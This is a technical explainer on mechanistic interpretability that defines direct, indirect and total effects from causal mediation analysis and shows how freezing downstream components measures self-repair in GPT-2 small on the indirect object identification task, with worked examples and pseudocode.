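# Direct and Total Effects in Neural Networks: Measuring Compensation by Freezing Downstream Components

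## Background: what removing a component shows and what it hides

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In ablation, one of the field's standard methods, a researcher deletes the output of one part of a trained network or replaces it with something uninformative, then runs the network again and measures how much the answer changes. It is natural to take the size of the change as a measure of the part's importance.

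In language models this reading can fail badly. In the best-known case, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how OpenAI's GPT-2 small arrives at that answer. They found three attention heads (small units that copy information from one place in the text to another) that pick up the name "Mary" and strongly promote it as the next word. When they removed all three at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

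With the three heads gone, other heads that had contributed little began to promote "Mary", and heads that had been lowering its score lowered it less. Researchers call this self-repair, or compensation. Because of it, the three heads contribute a lot to the right answer, yet removing them barely hurts the model's performance. Both measurements are valid, because the direct effect counts only what the heads themselves contribute to the output, while the total effect also includes every change that removing them causes later in the model. The gap between the two is the usual measure of compensation.

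### How a transformer adds up its answer

GPT-2 and nearly all later language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

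The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, and moves information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feedforward layer, processes each position separately, passing the vector there through many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total, and an MLP layer follows each attention layer.

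For measuring compensation, what matters is how these parts connect. None of them replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running sum at each position the residual stream, and described it as a channel through which all the layers communicate: a head or an MLP layer reads the sum so far and writes its own output back into it by addition. Anything that adds its output in this way counts as a component, whether it is a whole attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer or one neuron. At the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token, the final residual stream is

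$$r = e + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

where $e$ is the embedding and each $c_i$ is the output of one component at that position.

Two steps turn $r$ into logits. The first is the final normalisation. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies a learned gain and shift to each entry. (Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.) The second step multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The only trouble is the division, because $s$ itself depends on $r$. With $s$ fixed at one value, the rest is addition and multiplication by constants, and the logits split into one term per component, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based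 Language Models*, use to attribute predictions to components. For the two names it reads

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \frac{1}{s}\left(u \cdot e + \sum_i u \cdot c_i\right) + b$$

Here $u$ is the unembedding row for "Mary" minus the row for "John", adjusted for the mean subtraction and the gain, and $b$ is a constant. The term $u \cdot c_i / s$ is the amount component $i$ directly adds to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A head whose term is +1 adds one unit to this difference, regardless of how later components use its output.

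Later components usually use an earlier component's output, and the equation does not show this. A later component $j$ computes $c_j from the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier components have written. Removing an early component therefore removes its own term from the sum and can also change the later terms, because their inputs have changed. If a later head depends on the missing output, the removal does further damage. Alternatively, the head's term may change in a way that compensates for part of what was removed. Since the terms add, a researcher can record all of them with and without the early component and measure how much each one changed.

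### Ablating and freezing

Every such measurement starts with a clean run, which is a forward pass on the original prompt with no intervention. The researcher stores each component's output during this run. Ablation then replaces one of those outputs. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different prompt.

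Wang and colleagues, who use the term "knockout", used mean ablation. Their reference prompts had the same sentence structure as the originals but three unrelated names, so an ablated head's output could still indicate that a name belonged in this place, but not which name. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used resample ablation with outputs from 15 other prompts for each measurement, because the effect of a single replacement varied a good deal. The same head can look more or less important depending on the replacement value, because each choice removes different information. Zeros also remove the component's average output, which later components may rely on as a constant, whereas a mean preserves whatever the reference prompts have in common.

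Freezing a later component holds it at its activation from the clean run while the researcher changes something earlier in the model. The frozen component writes the same output as before, even though the residual stream it reads from has changed. If the researcher ablates one head and freezes every later component along with the scale $s$, only the head's own term in the sum can change. If the later components recompute instead, their responses to the ablation also affect the sum. Comparing the two runs separates what the head writes to the output from what it causes other components to write.

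### The indirect object identification task

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), which has become the standard test case for self-repair. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt mentions two people and repeats the name of the subject (here, John). The model has to name the other person, the indirect object (here, Mary).

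The score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average score was 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that the next word will be a name, so the score measures only how strongly the model favors one name over the other.

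Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that signal to turn the final position's attention away from "John". Compensation happens in the last stage, where three groups of heads write to the output.

The name mover heads are the three from the opening example, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On average they give "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59, and they copy whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by computing what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

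Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name movers. They attend to names in much the same way as the name movers but lower the logits of those names, so in the clean run they reduce the model's preference for "Mary". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that on ordinary text, head 10.7 mostly reduces overconfident repetition. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. The head's output therefore depends on what earlier components predict, and it has less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

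Backup name mover heads contribute little to the answer in the clean run and more once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues listed eight, counting every head outside their other groups whose effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two favour the subject. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before name mover 10.0. Because heads in the same layer run in parallel and 10.0 comes later, the removal cannot have changed the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. They are therefore not backups in the strict sense of later components that compensate for the removal.

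The backups do matter as a group, though. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together caused 1.9 times the damage predicted by summing the heads' individual effects.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect and after

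In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove what earlier layers have written by reading it and writing its negative. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 were the first clear case of a model compensating for an ablation. The researchers did not know whether this happened elsewhere, and they guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

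McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found late MLP layers that suppress the model's leading candidate in the clean run, and suppress it less when the attention layer that promotes it is ablated. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout might still add to the effect in models trained with it.

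Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on general text in several families of models. Self-repair appeared there too, but it was incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. They traced part of the self-repair to the final normalisation, which is not a component, and concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

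Four papers from 2026 reopened the question, and all four revisit the IOI task. Two of them deal with components that ordinary tests miss. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed that a component's score when altered alone also depends on the state of the rest of the model, which is why backup heads look unimportant in one-at-a-time tests. Gong and colleagues based a search method on the same observation. They first remove the name movers, then look for heads whose removal now does more harm than it did before.

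Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reject Rushing and Nanda's conclusion in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that most compensating parts already oppose the component at a fixed rate in the clean run, and that ablating it only removes this opposition. If they are right, much of what looks like a backup switching on was already active before the ablation.

In the most recent of the four, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the IOI task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found that, for damage of similar size, the larger models compensated for a smaller share of it. Most of the detailed findings about backup heads come from GPT-2 small, which is smaller than all six models, so they may well overstate how much a large model compensates on this task.

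## Defining direct, indirect and total effects

The exact definitions of direct and total effects come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that epidemiologists and social scientists use to work out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. These definitions carry over well to transformers, but "indirect" now has several incompatible meanings in the interpretability literature.

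### The forward pass as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, most of which have a function that computes their value from other variables. The few without a function take their values from outside. In a language model, the prompt comes from outside and determines every activation and, finally, every logit. The causal graph is the network's computation graph, so nobody has to infer it from data. McGrath and colleagues, who set this out for transformers, add that they are describing the network's own computation, not whether the model represents or reasons about causes in the world.

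Interventions on the causal model are written with the $do$ operator. Let $Z$ be the output of some component and $z$ its value in the clean run on prompt $x$. Then $do(Z=z')$ means replacing the function that computes $Z$ with the constant $z'$. Everything earlier in the network keeps its clean value, and everything later is recomputed. Let $Y$ be the output of interest, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Its value is $Y(x)$ in the clean run and $Y(x \mid do(Z=z'))$ after the intervention. Zero, mean and resample ablation differ only in the choice of $z'$. Freezing a later component is also an intervention.

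### The two formulas

McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of changing $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$ as

$$TE = Y(x \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(x \mid do(Z=z))$$

The total effect is the change in the output when we change the component's value and recompute everything after it. Because $z$ is the component's value on the input $x$, the second term is the clean output, $Y(x)$.

For the direct effect, let $M$ stand for all the other activations in the network and $m(x)$ for their values in the clean run. Then

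$$DE = Y(x \mid do(Z=z',\, M=m(x))) - Y(x \mid do(Z=z))$$

A component's direct effect is the change in the output when the component changes and every other activation stays at its clean value. Changing the component does not affect earlier activations, so in practice the researcher only has to freeze the later ones.

If the frozen set includes the final normalisation scale $s$, only the component's own term changes. For component $i$, with clean output $c_i$ and replacement $c_i'$, this gives

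$$DE = \frac{u \cdot (c_i' - c_i)}{s}$$

where $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises "Mary" over "John". A component that writes only at an earlier position in the prompt has a direct effect of exactly zero, because its output is not part of the final sum at the last position. It can matter only if some attention head carries its output there.

Under zero ablation, $c_i'$ is zero, so the direct effect is $-u \cdot c_i / s$, the negative of the component's contribution in the clean run. McGrath and colleagues derive this but then write that the two are equal, which is a sign error. The error is easy to make because much of the literature uses "direct effect" for the clean contribution. Rushing and Nanda, for example, use it this way and write $\Delta DE$ for the change under ablation, which is the direct effect as defined above.

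A pair of toy models from McGrath and colleagues shows how the formulas behave. One component writes a number $a$, a later component writes a number $f$, and the output is their sum. In the erasure model, $f$ is always the negative of whatever the earlier component writes. In the self-repair model, $f$ is zero as long as the earlier component writes $a$, and becomes $a$ otherwise. Setting the earlier component to zero gives the following:

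| | Clean output | Ablated, later component frozen | Ablated, later component free | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $0$ | $-a$ | $0$ | $-a$ | $0$ |
| Self-repair | $a$ | $0$ | $a$ | $-a$ | $0$ |

Ablating the component does not reduce performance in either model, although it removes the component's own contribution in both. The component also has the same direct effect and the same total effect in both models, and hence the same gap between the two effects, so these measurements alone cannot be used to distinguish an eraser from a backup.

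### A small total effect that hides two large ones

Statisticians described this pattern long before it was studied in transformers. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates it with an example from Hesslow (1976). Doctors suspect that a contraceptive pill causes thrombosis, but the pill also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can themselves cause thrombosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that for every 100,000 women the pill directly causes 30 extra cases and prevents 28 by preventing pregnancies. A trial would find two extra cases, so the pill would look almost harmless, but it would still cause 30 per 100,000 among women who would not have become pregnant anyway. Pearl prefers the direct effect for explanation because it reflects a stable biological relationship, while the total effect varies with marital status and other factors that affect the chance of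 pregnancy.

In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers corresponds to taking the pill, and the later heads that offset most of the loss correspond to pregnancy. The pill's two routes to thrombosis have opposite signs, but its prevention of pregnancies is not a reaction to the thrombosis it causes. Two routes through a network can likewise have opposite signs without one being a reaction to the other.

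Robins and Greenland proposed the definition of the direct effect in 1992, before Pearl's paper, under the name "pure direct effect". *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a history of Robins's work, explains it with a trial of an anti-smoking programme, where the outcome is a heart attack and the mediator is high blood pressure. The pure direct effect compares two imagined outcomes for the same people. In one, they keep smoking. In the other, they quit, but their blood pressure is what it would have been if they had kept smoking.

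Pearl kept the definition, renamed it the natural direct effect, and contrasted it with a controlled direct effect, for which the investigator holds the mediator at one chosen level for everyone. To show how the two can differ, Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because aspirin is held at the patient's untreated level, which is none. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin held at a full dose is not zero.

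Freezing later components at their clean-run activations gives a natural direct effect. Freezing them at zero, or at their average over many prompts, would give a controlled direct effect. If everything later is frozen, including the scale, the level at which the components are frozen doesn't matter, because the output is then a sum and the frozen terms cancel. The level can matter if some later components are free to recompute, because their response can depend on it.

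The natural direct effect is hard to measure in medicine because it requires the mediator value that a treated patient would have had without treatment, and no trial observes the same patient under both conditions at once. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, proved that even a randomised crossover trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, researchers then abandoned natural effects for nine years as void of empirical content. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same prompt as often as needed, store every activation and put any of them back, and can therefore evaluate both formulas exactly on a single prompt, without statistical assumptions.

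### Component as cause, input as cause

So far, the cause has been a change in a component, and the mediators have been the components after it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2 and other models. Their cause was instead an edit to the prompt, and their mediator was a neuron or an attention head.

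One prompt Vig and colleagues used is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, and this rise is the total effect of the edit. To measure the part that does not depend on a particular neuron, they ran the edited prompt while holding the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt. They called the resulting change in the ratio the natural direct effect. To measure the natural indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes on the "man" prompt, and let the rest of the model run.

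This last procedure is ordinary activation patching, and it is the same operation as resample ablation. With $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the other one and $z(x')$ for the component's value there, the change in output is

$$Y(x \mid do(Z=z(x'))) - Y(x)$$

McGrath and colleagues treat the component as the cause, so they call this number the component's total effect. Vig and colleagues treat the input as the cause, so for them the same experiment measures, apart from a rescaling, the indirect effect of the input through the component.

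| | Component as cause | Input as cause |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The component's output, from $z(x)$ to $z(x')$ | The prompt, from $x$ to $x'$ |
| Mediator | The later components | The component |
| Total effect | Patch the component and let everything later recompute | Run the model on $x'$ instead of $x$ |
| Direct effect | Patch the component and freeze everything later | Run the model on $x'$ with the component held at $z(x)$ |
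| Indirect effect | Whatever reaches the output through later components | Patch the component and let everything later recompute |

The meaning of "direct" depends even more than that of "indirect" on whether the input or the component is treated as the cause. If the input is the cause, the direct effect covers every path that avoids the chosen component, including long paths through dozens of other heads and MLP layers. If the component is the cause, the direct effect covers only the path from the component's output straight to the logits. Patching a component also changes what it writes straight to the logits, so an "indirect effect" in the sense of Vig and colleagues includes that contribution. A name mover that only promotes "Mary" would therefore have a large indirect effect in their terms, but none when the component is treated as the cause.

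Current papers differ on whether they treat the input or the component as the cause. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the input as the cause and describe activation patching as an estimate of the natural indirect effect. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, cite Vig and colleagues for the method but treat the component as the cause. They refer to the total effect of patching a component and subtract its direct effect to get the indirect effect. Measuring compensation requires treating the component as the cause, because the aim is to find out how later components change when an earlier one does.

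### Defining the remainder

It is tempting to suppose that whatever part of the total effect is not direct must be the indirect effect. Whether the two add up depends on how one defines "indirect", and McGrath and colleagues' definition does not make them add up. Their formula is

$$IE = Y(x \mid do(Z=z,\, M=m(x'))) - Y(x \mid do(Z=z))$$

The component keeps its clean value, and the mediators take the values they have on another prompt, $x'$. Those values reflect every difference between the two prompts, including those unrelated to the ablated component. If no later component takes input from the ablated one, the later components cannot respond to the ablation, and the total effect equals the direct effect. But their values on $x'$ still differ from their values on $x$, so the formula will usually return a nonzero indirect effect, possibly a large one, even though the ablated component has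 no indirect influence.

Pearl's definition avoids this by setting the mediators to the values they would take on the *same* prompt if the cause were changed. In a network, the researcher ablates the component, records how every later component responds, then restores the component's clean output while holding the later ones at their recorded values. If no later component reads the ablated one, the result is correctly zero.

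Even so, the direct effect and Pearl's indirect effect need not sum to the total. With the scale fixed and every later component among the mediators, they do sum, since the logits are then a sum of separate terms. A scale that recomputes is enough to break this. Suppose a component contributes 2 to the sum before division, everything else contributes 4, and the scale is 2. Ablating the component removes the 2, raises everything else to 4.5 and lowers the scale to 1.8. (The figures are made up.)

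| Run | Output | Change from clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $(2+4)/2 = 3$ | |
| Component ablated, everything later frozen | $(0+4)/2 = 2$ | $-1$ (direct effect) |
| Component ablated, everything later free | $(0+4.5)/1.8 = 2.5$ | $-0.5$ (total effect) |
| Component restored, everything later at its post-ablation value | $(2+4.5)/1.8 \approx 3.61$ | $+0.61$ (Pearl's indirect effect) |

The direct and indirect effects sum to −0.39, while the total effect is −0.5. They differ because the smaller scale magnifies the component's own term only when that term is present, and it is absent from the ablated run. Scoring the output as a probability instead of a logit also makes the sum differ from the total, as does counting only some of the later components as mediators. Vig and colleagues were surprised that their direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total, given how nonlinear the models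 are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the match on the pronoun-resolution prompts to the very small edit, "she" to "he", which limits interaction between a head and the rest of the model.

In an extreme case, the total effect comes entirely from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie in which a patient recovers because a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. The direct effect is zero because the drug cannot fight the disease without the activated proteins, and the indirect effect is zero because the proteins cannot fight it without the drug.

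It is safer, then, to measure the total and direct effects and define the remainder as the difference between them. The clean run cancels in the subtraction:

$$TE - DE = Y(x \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(x \mid do(Z=z',\, M=m(x)))$$

The gap between the total and direct effects compares two runs in which the component is ablated. The runs differ only in whether later components are free to respond, which is the comparison needed to study compensation. Robins and Greenland called this gap the total indirect effect, and it always sums with their pure direct effect to give the total effect. Equivalently, Pearl writes the total effect as the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from ablated back to clean.

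The drawback is that the gap between the total and direct effects includes all of the interaction. In the drug example, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect attributes the whole recovery to the gap. Pearl warned in 2014 that such a difference may not be a suitable definition of an indirect effect in nonlinear systems, which is a good reason to call it a gap and leave open what produces it.

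A large gap between total and direct effects can also arise without compensation. Poonia and Jain studied how the persona in a prompt, such as "Asian student" or "good student", changes a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the first few MLP layers had a large total effect, but only MLP layers near the end of the model had any direct effect. The gap for the early layers was therefore nearly as large as their total effect. It arose because later layers used what the early layers had written, without offsetting any of it.

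### Signs and conversions

As in the formulas above, every effect is the ablated output minus the clean output. Removing a helpful component therefore has a negative direct effect, and if later components partly compensate, the gap (the total effect minus the direct effect) is positive. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it has a direct effect of about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so the gap is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

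Removing a component that hurts the answer, such as a negative name mover, has a positive direct effect, so compensation shows up as a negative gap. In general, the gap and the direct effect have opposite signs when later components compensate. If they have the same sign, later components are adding to the direct change. When this follows the loss of a helpful head, Rushing and Nanda call it downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

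Many papers subtract in the opposite order, clean minus ablated, so that important components get positive scores. Multiplying each effect by −1 converts between the two conventions. The order of subtraction in the gap also reverses, so if a paper reports a direct effect $D$ and a total effect $T$, both as clean minus ablated, the gap is $D - T$. The same formula works for papers that list a head's clean contribution next to the drop in the logit, and Rushing and Nanda's figures again give 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Using the clean contribution as $D$ is exact for zero ablation and approximate for resample ablation, where the replacement may itself add a little to the correct logit.

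Converting a result between conventions sometimes changes the name of the effect as well as its sign. For name mover 9.9 on the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a natural indirect effect of +0.294. They treat the input as the cause and subtract the patched output from the clean one. If we instead treat the component as the cause and subtract the clean output from the ablated one, this is a total effect of −0.294.

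Vig and colleagues' scores are proportional changes in a ratio of probabilities, so they require a different conversion. Changing "nurse" to "man", for example, gives a score of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Adding 1 to the score and taking the natural logarithm gives the change in the logit difference, which is about 4.5 here. This conversion works for individual prompts but not for averaged scores, because the logarithm of an average is generally not the average of the logarithms.

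Poonia and Jain patched activations from a clean run into an altered one and subtracted the altered output from the patched output. Their results cannot be converted into ablation effects, even by flipping the sign, because the rest of the model was running on a different prompt.

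## Measuring the direct effect by freezing everything downstream

A researcher measures a direct effect by overwriting activations while the model computes, which creates a run that no ordinary prompt would produce. The component the researcher changes is the sender, and whatever takes up the change is the receiver. For a direct effect on the prediction, the receiver is the final residual stream.

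### A running example

A model with three components and invented numbers is small enough to check by hand. The logit of the correct token is

$$\text{logit} = A + B + M + 1$$

where $A$ is the contribution of an attention head, $B$ that of a later head, $M$ that of a still later MLP layer, and 1 stands for everything else. The final scale stays fixed, and all the numbers are in logits. Head A contributes 2 in the clean run and 0 when ablated. The later components follow the rules

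$$B = 1 - 0.4A \qquad M = -0.3(A + B)$$

so B contributes more when A contributes less, and M removes 30% of whatever the two heads write together. In the clean run, $B = 0.2$ and $M = -0.66$, which gives a logit of 2.54.

To measure A's direct effect, we set A to 0 and keep the other two at their clean values, 0.2 and −0.66. The logit is then 0 + 0.2 − 0.66 + 1 = 0.54. Subtracting the clean logit gives a direct effect of 0.54 − 2.54 = −2.0. The rules for B and M are used only to compute their clean values.

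### The procedure

1. Run the model on the original prompt with no intervention. Save every component's output, the final normalisation scale and the logits.
2. Get the sender's replacement value. For resample ablation, run the model on the other prompt and save the sender's output there. For mean ablation, average the sender's output over the reference prompts. Zero ablation needs no extra run.
3. Run the model on the original prompt again. Overwrite the sender's output with the replacement, and overwrite every later component's output and the final scale with their clean values.
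4. Compute the score from the new logits and subtract the clean score.

In pseudocode:

```
clean = run(prompt, save = component outputs, final scale, logits)
new   = run(other_prompt, save = sender output)

function frozen_score(value):
    fixed = copy of clean component outputs and final scale
    fixed[sender] = value
    return score(run(prompt, overwrite = fixed))

direct_effect = frozen_score(new[sender])   - score(clean.logits)
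sanity_check  = frozen_score(clean[sender]) - score(clean.logits)   # must be 0
```

The pseudocode freezes every component except the sender, including earlier ones. Freezing the earlier components changes nothing, because they already have their clean values, and it avoids mistakes about which components come after the sender. Layer numbers alone do not determine this. In GPT-2, an MLP layer takes in the output of the attention heads in the same layer, so it is downstream of them. The Pythia models compute the two in parallel, so the MLP layer is not downstream of those heads.

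With resample ablation, testing one sender takes three forward passes, and each further sender on the same pair of prompts takes one more. Testing all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small separately therefore takes 158 passes. The cache holds a vector of 768 numbers for each component at each token position. At four bytes per number, that is about 0.5 MB per position, or 10 MB for a 20-token prompt and 245 MB for 512 tokens.

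### The unembedding shortcut

For logits, the formula given earlier for the direct effect can replace the frozen run, and its derivation is short. Let $r$ be the final residual stream in the clean run, $c$ the sender's clean output and $c'$ its replacement, all at the last position. In the frozen run, every other term in the sum keeps its clean value, so the final residual stream is

$$r' = r - c + c'$$

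With the scale fixed at its clean value $s$, the score is $u \cdot r / s + b$ in the clean run, where $u$ is the unembedding direction for the score and $b$ is a constant. Subtracting this from the score in the frozen run gives

$$DE = \left(\frac{u \cdot r'}{s} + b\right) - \left(\frac{u \cdot r}{s} + b\right) = \frac{u \cdot (c' - c)}{s}$$

Everything except the sender's contribution cancels, so two forward passes, one on each prompt, are enough to compute the exact direct effects of all 156 components in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues use this derivation to connect the direct effect with the logit lens, a method that multiplies an internal activation by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens get the highest logits. The method is also called direct logit attribution when it is applied to a single component's output.

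If the score is a single token's logit and not a difference between two, it helps to first subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, as McGrath and colleagues do, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the shortcut, $u$ is then the token's unembedding row minus the average row.

The formula is linear in $c'$, so averaging the direct effects over 15 replacement prompts gives the same number as computing the direct effect once with the average of the 15 replacement outputs. Resample and mean ablation over the same prompts therefore give the same average direct effect when everything downstream is frozen. Their total effects can still differ, because a later component's response to the average input may not equal the average of its responses to the individual inputs.

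The division by $s$ is easy to leave out. Wang and colleagues omitted it when they plotted how strongly the name movers write towards each name, and noted that the values were not properly scaled. On a single prompt, the omission changes neither the sign of a component's contribution nor the ranking of components. But the result is no longer in logits, so it cannot be subtracted from a total effect.

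The shortcut is exact only if the frozen set includes the final scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removed the output of each head in GPT-2 small and let the final scale recompute. The results differed from the shortcut's by an average of 49% of the average effect size, so a reported direct effect is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the final scale was frozen.

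### When the clean output is enough

The direct effect of zero ablation is exactly the negative of the sender's clean contribution, $u \cdot c / s$. For resample ablation, this is only an approximation. Rushing and Nanda expect it to hold for most heads because their replacement text is unrelated to the original, so a head is unlikely to promote the same token on both. McGrath and colleagues found that an ablated layer's remaining contribution was close to zero only on average, so the approximation is more reliable for averages than for a single pair of prompts.

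It should also work well for the name movers on the IOI task. The replacement prompts contain three random names, so a name mover's replacement output mostly promotes names other than "Mary" and "John" and adds little to the difference between them.

It works less well if both prompts call for similar answers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The replacement prompts changed the start year to one ending in 01. A component that promotes years after 32 on the original prompt will promote years after 01 on the replacement, and these include all the correct answers. It may strongly promote "40" on both prompts, in which case its clean contribution to that logit is large but its direct effect is small.

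Hanna and colleagues mostly relied on the logit lens, without the final normalisation. To check its results, they measured the direct effects of the three neurons in MLP layer 10 that mattered most for the task by patching only the route from each neuron to the logits. Both methods gave essentially the same pattern of promoted and suppressed years for each neuron, and differed only in magnitude. The same was true of the summed effects of the top ten neurons. Patching the ten together also matched the sum of their separate effects, as the linear formula predicts.

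A difference in magnitude is expected because the logit lens ignores both the scale and the replacement output. The check therefore supports using the logit lens to see which tokens a component promotes, but not to measure a gap, which depends on exact sizes. The test is also fairly easy, because ten of the layer's 3,072 neurons probably change the final scale very little. Hanna and colleagues report that their results for whole MLP layers and attention heads also hold up, although their plots cover only the neurons.

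### Why only the last position counts

A component that writes only at an earlier position has no direct effect on the prediction, because its output can reach the last position only through later attention heads, which the procedure freezes. Even the duplicate token heads have no direct effect, although the rest of the circuit depends on them. These heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. For the same reason, Hanna and colleagues patched components only at the end of the sentence when they looked for direct contributions to the logits.

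In ordinary text the model makes a prediction at every position, so "last" means the position whose prediction the researcher is scoring. Ablating a head throughout a 512-token passage gives 512 direct effects, each of which depends only on the head's output at that position. The total effect at a position can also depend on the ablation at earlier positions. To compare direct and total effects, the researcher has to ablate the head at the same positions in both measurements. Otherwise the difference between them will include the effects of ablations made in only one measurement.

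### From the logits to any receiver

Freezing can also isolate the effect of one component on another. The receiver is often the query, key or value input of an attention head. The head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each available position. It then copies information, called values, from those positions in proportion to the weights.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They therefore looked for earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries at the last position, using a method they called path patching. For one sender and a set of receivers, it takes four forward passes:

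1. Run the model on the new prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender at its value from the new prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Save the value that each receiver would take, without letting it affect anything later.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with the sender back at its original value. Set the receivers to the values saved in the third pass, let everything after them recompute, and compare the score with the clean score.

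Wang and colleagues let MLP layers and layer norms recompute in the third pass, so they freeze only attention heads. If the receiver is the final residual stream and the researcher also freezes the MLP layers and the final layer norm scale, the result is the direct effect on the logits.

Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, clearly lowered the logit difference when patched into the name movers' queries. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the four S-inhibition heads because they normally keep the name movers from attending to the subject.

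The score from the fourth pass is not a direct effect on the logits, because components after the receiver can still respond. In the running example, let A be the sender and B the receiver. In the third pass A is 0, so B would be 1 instead of 0.2, and A's direct effect on B is +0.8. In the fourth pass A returns to 2, B is 1, and M recomputes to −0.3 × 3 = −0.9. The logit is 3.1, only 0.56 above the clean value, because M has removed 0.24 of the 0.8. Researchers can measure the sender's effect on the receiver itself by reading the receiver in the third pass. When the receiver is a head's query, the change in the head's attention weights is a convenient measure.

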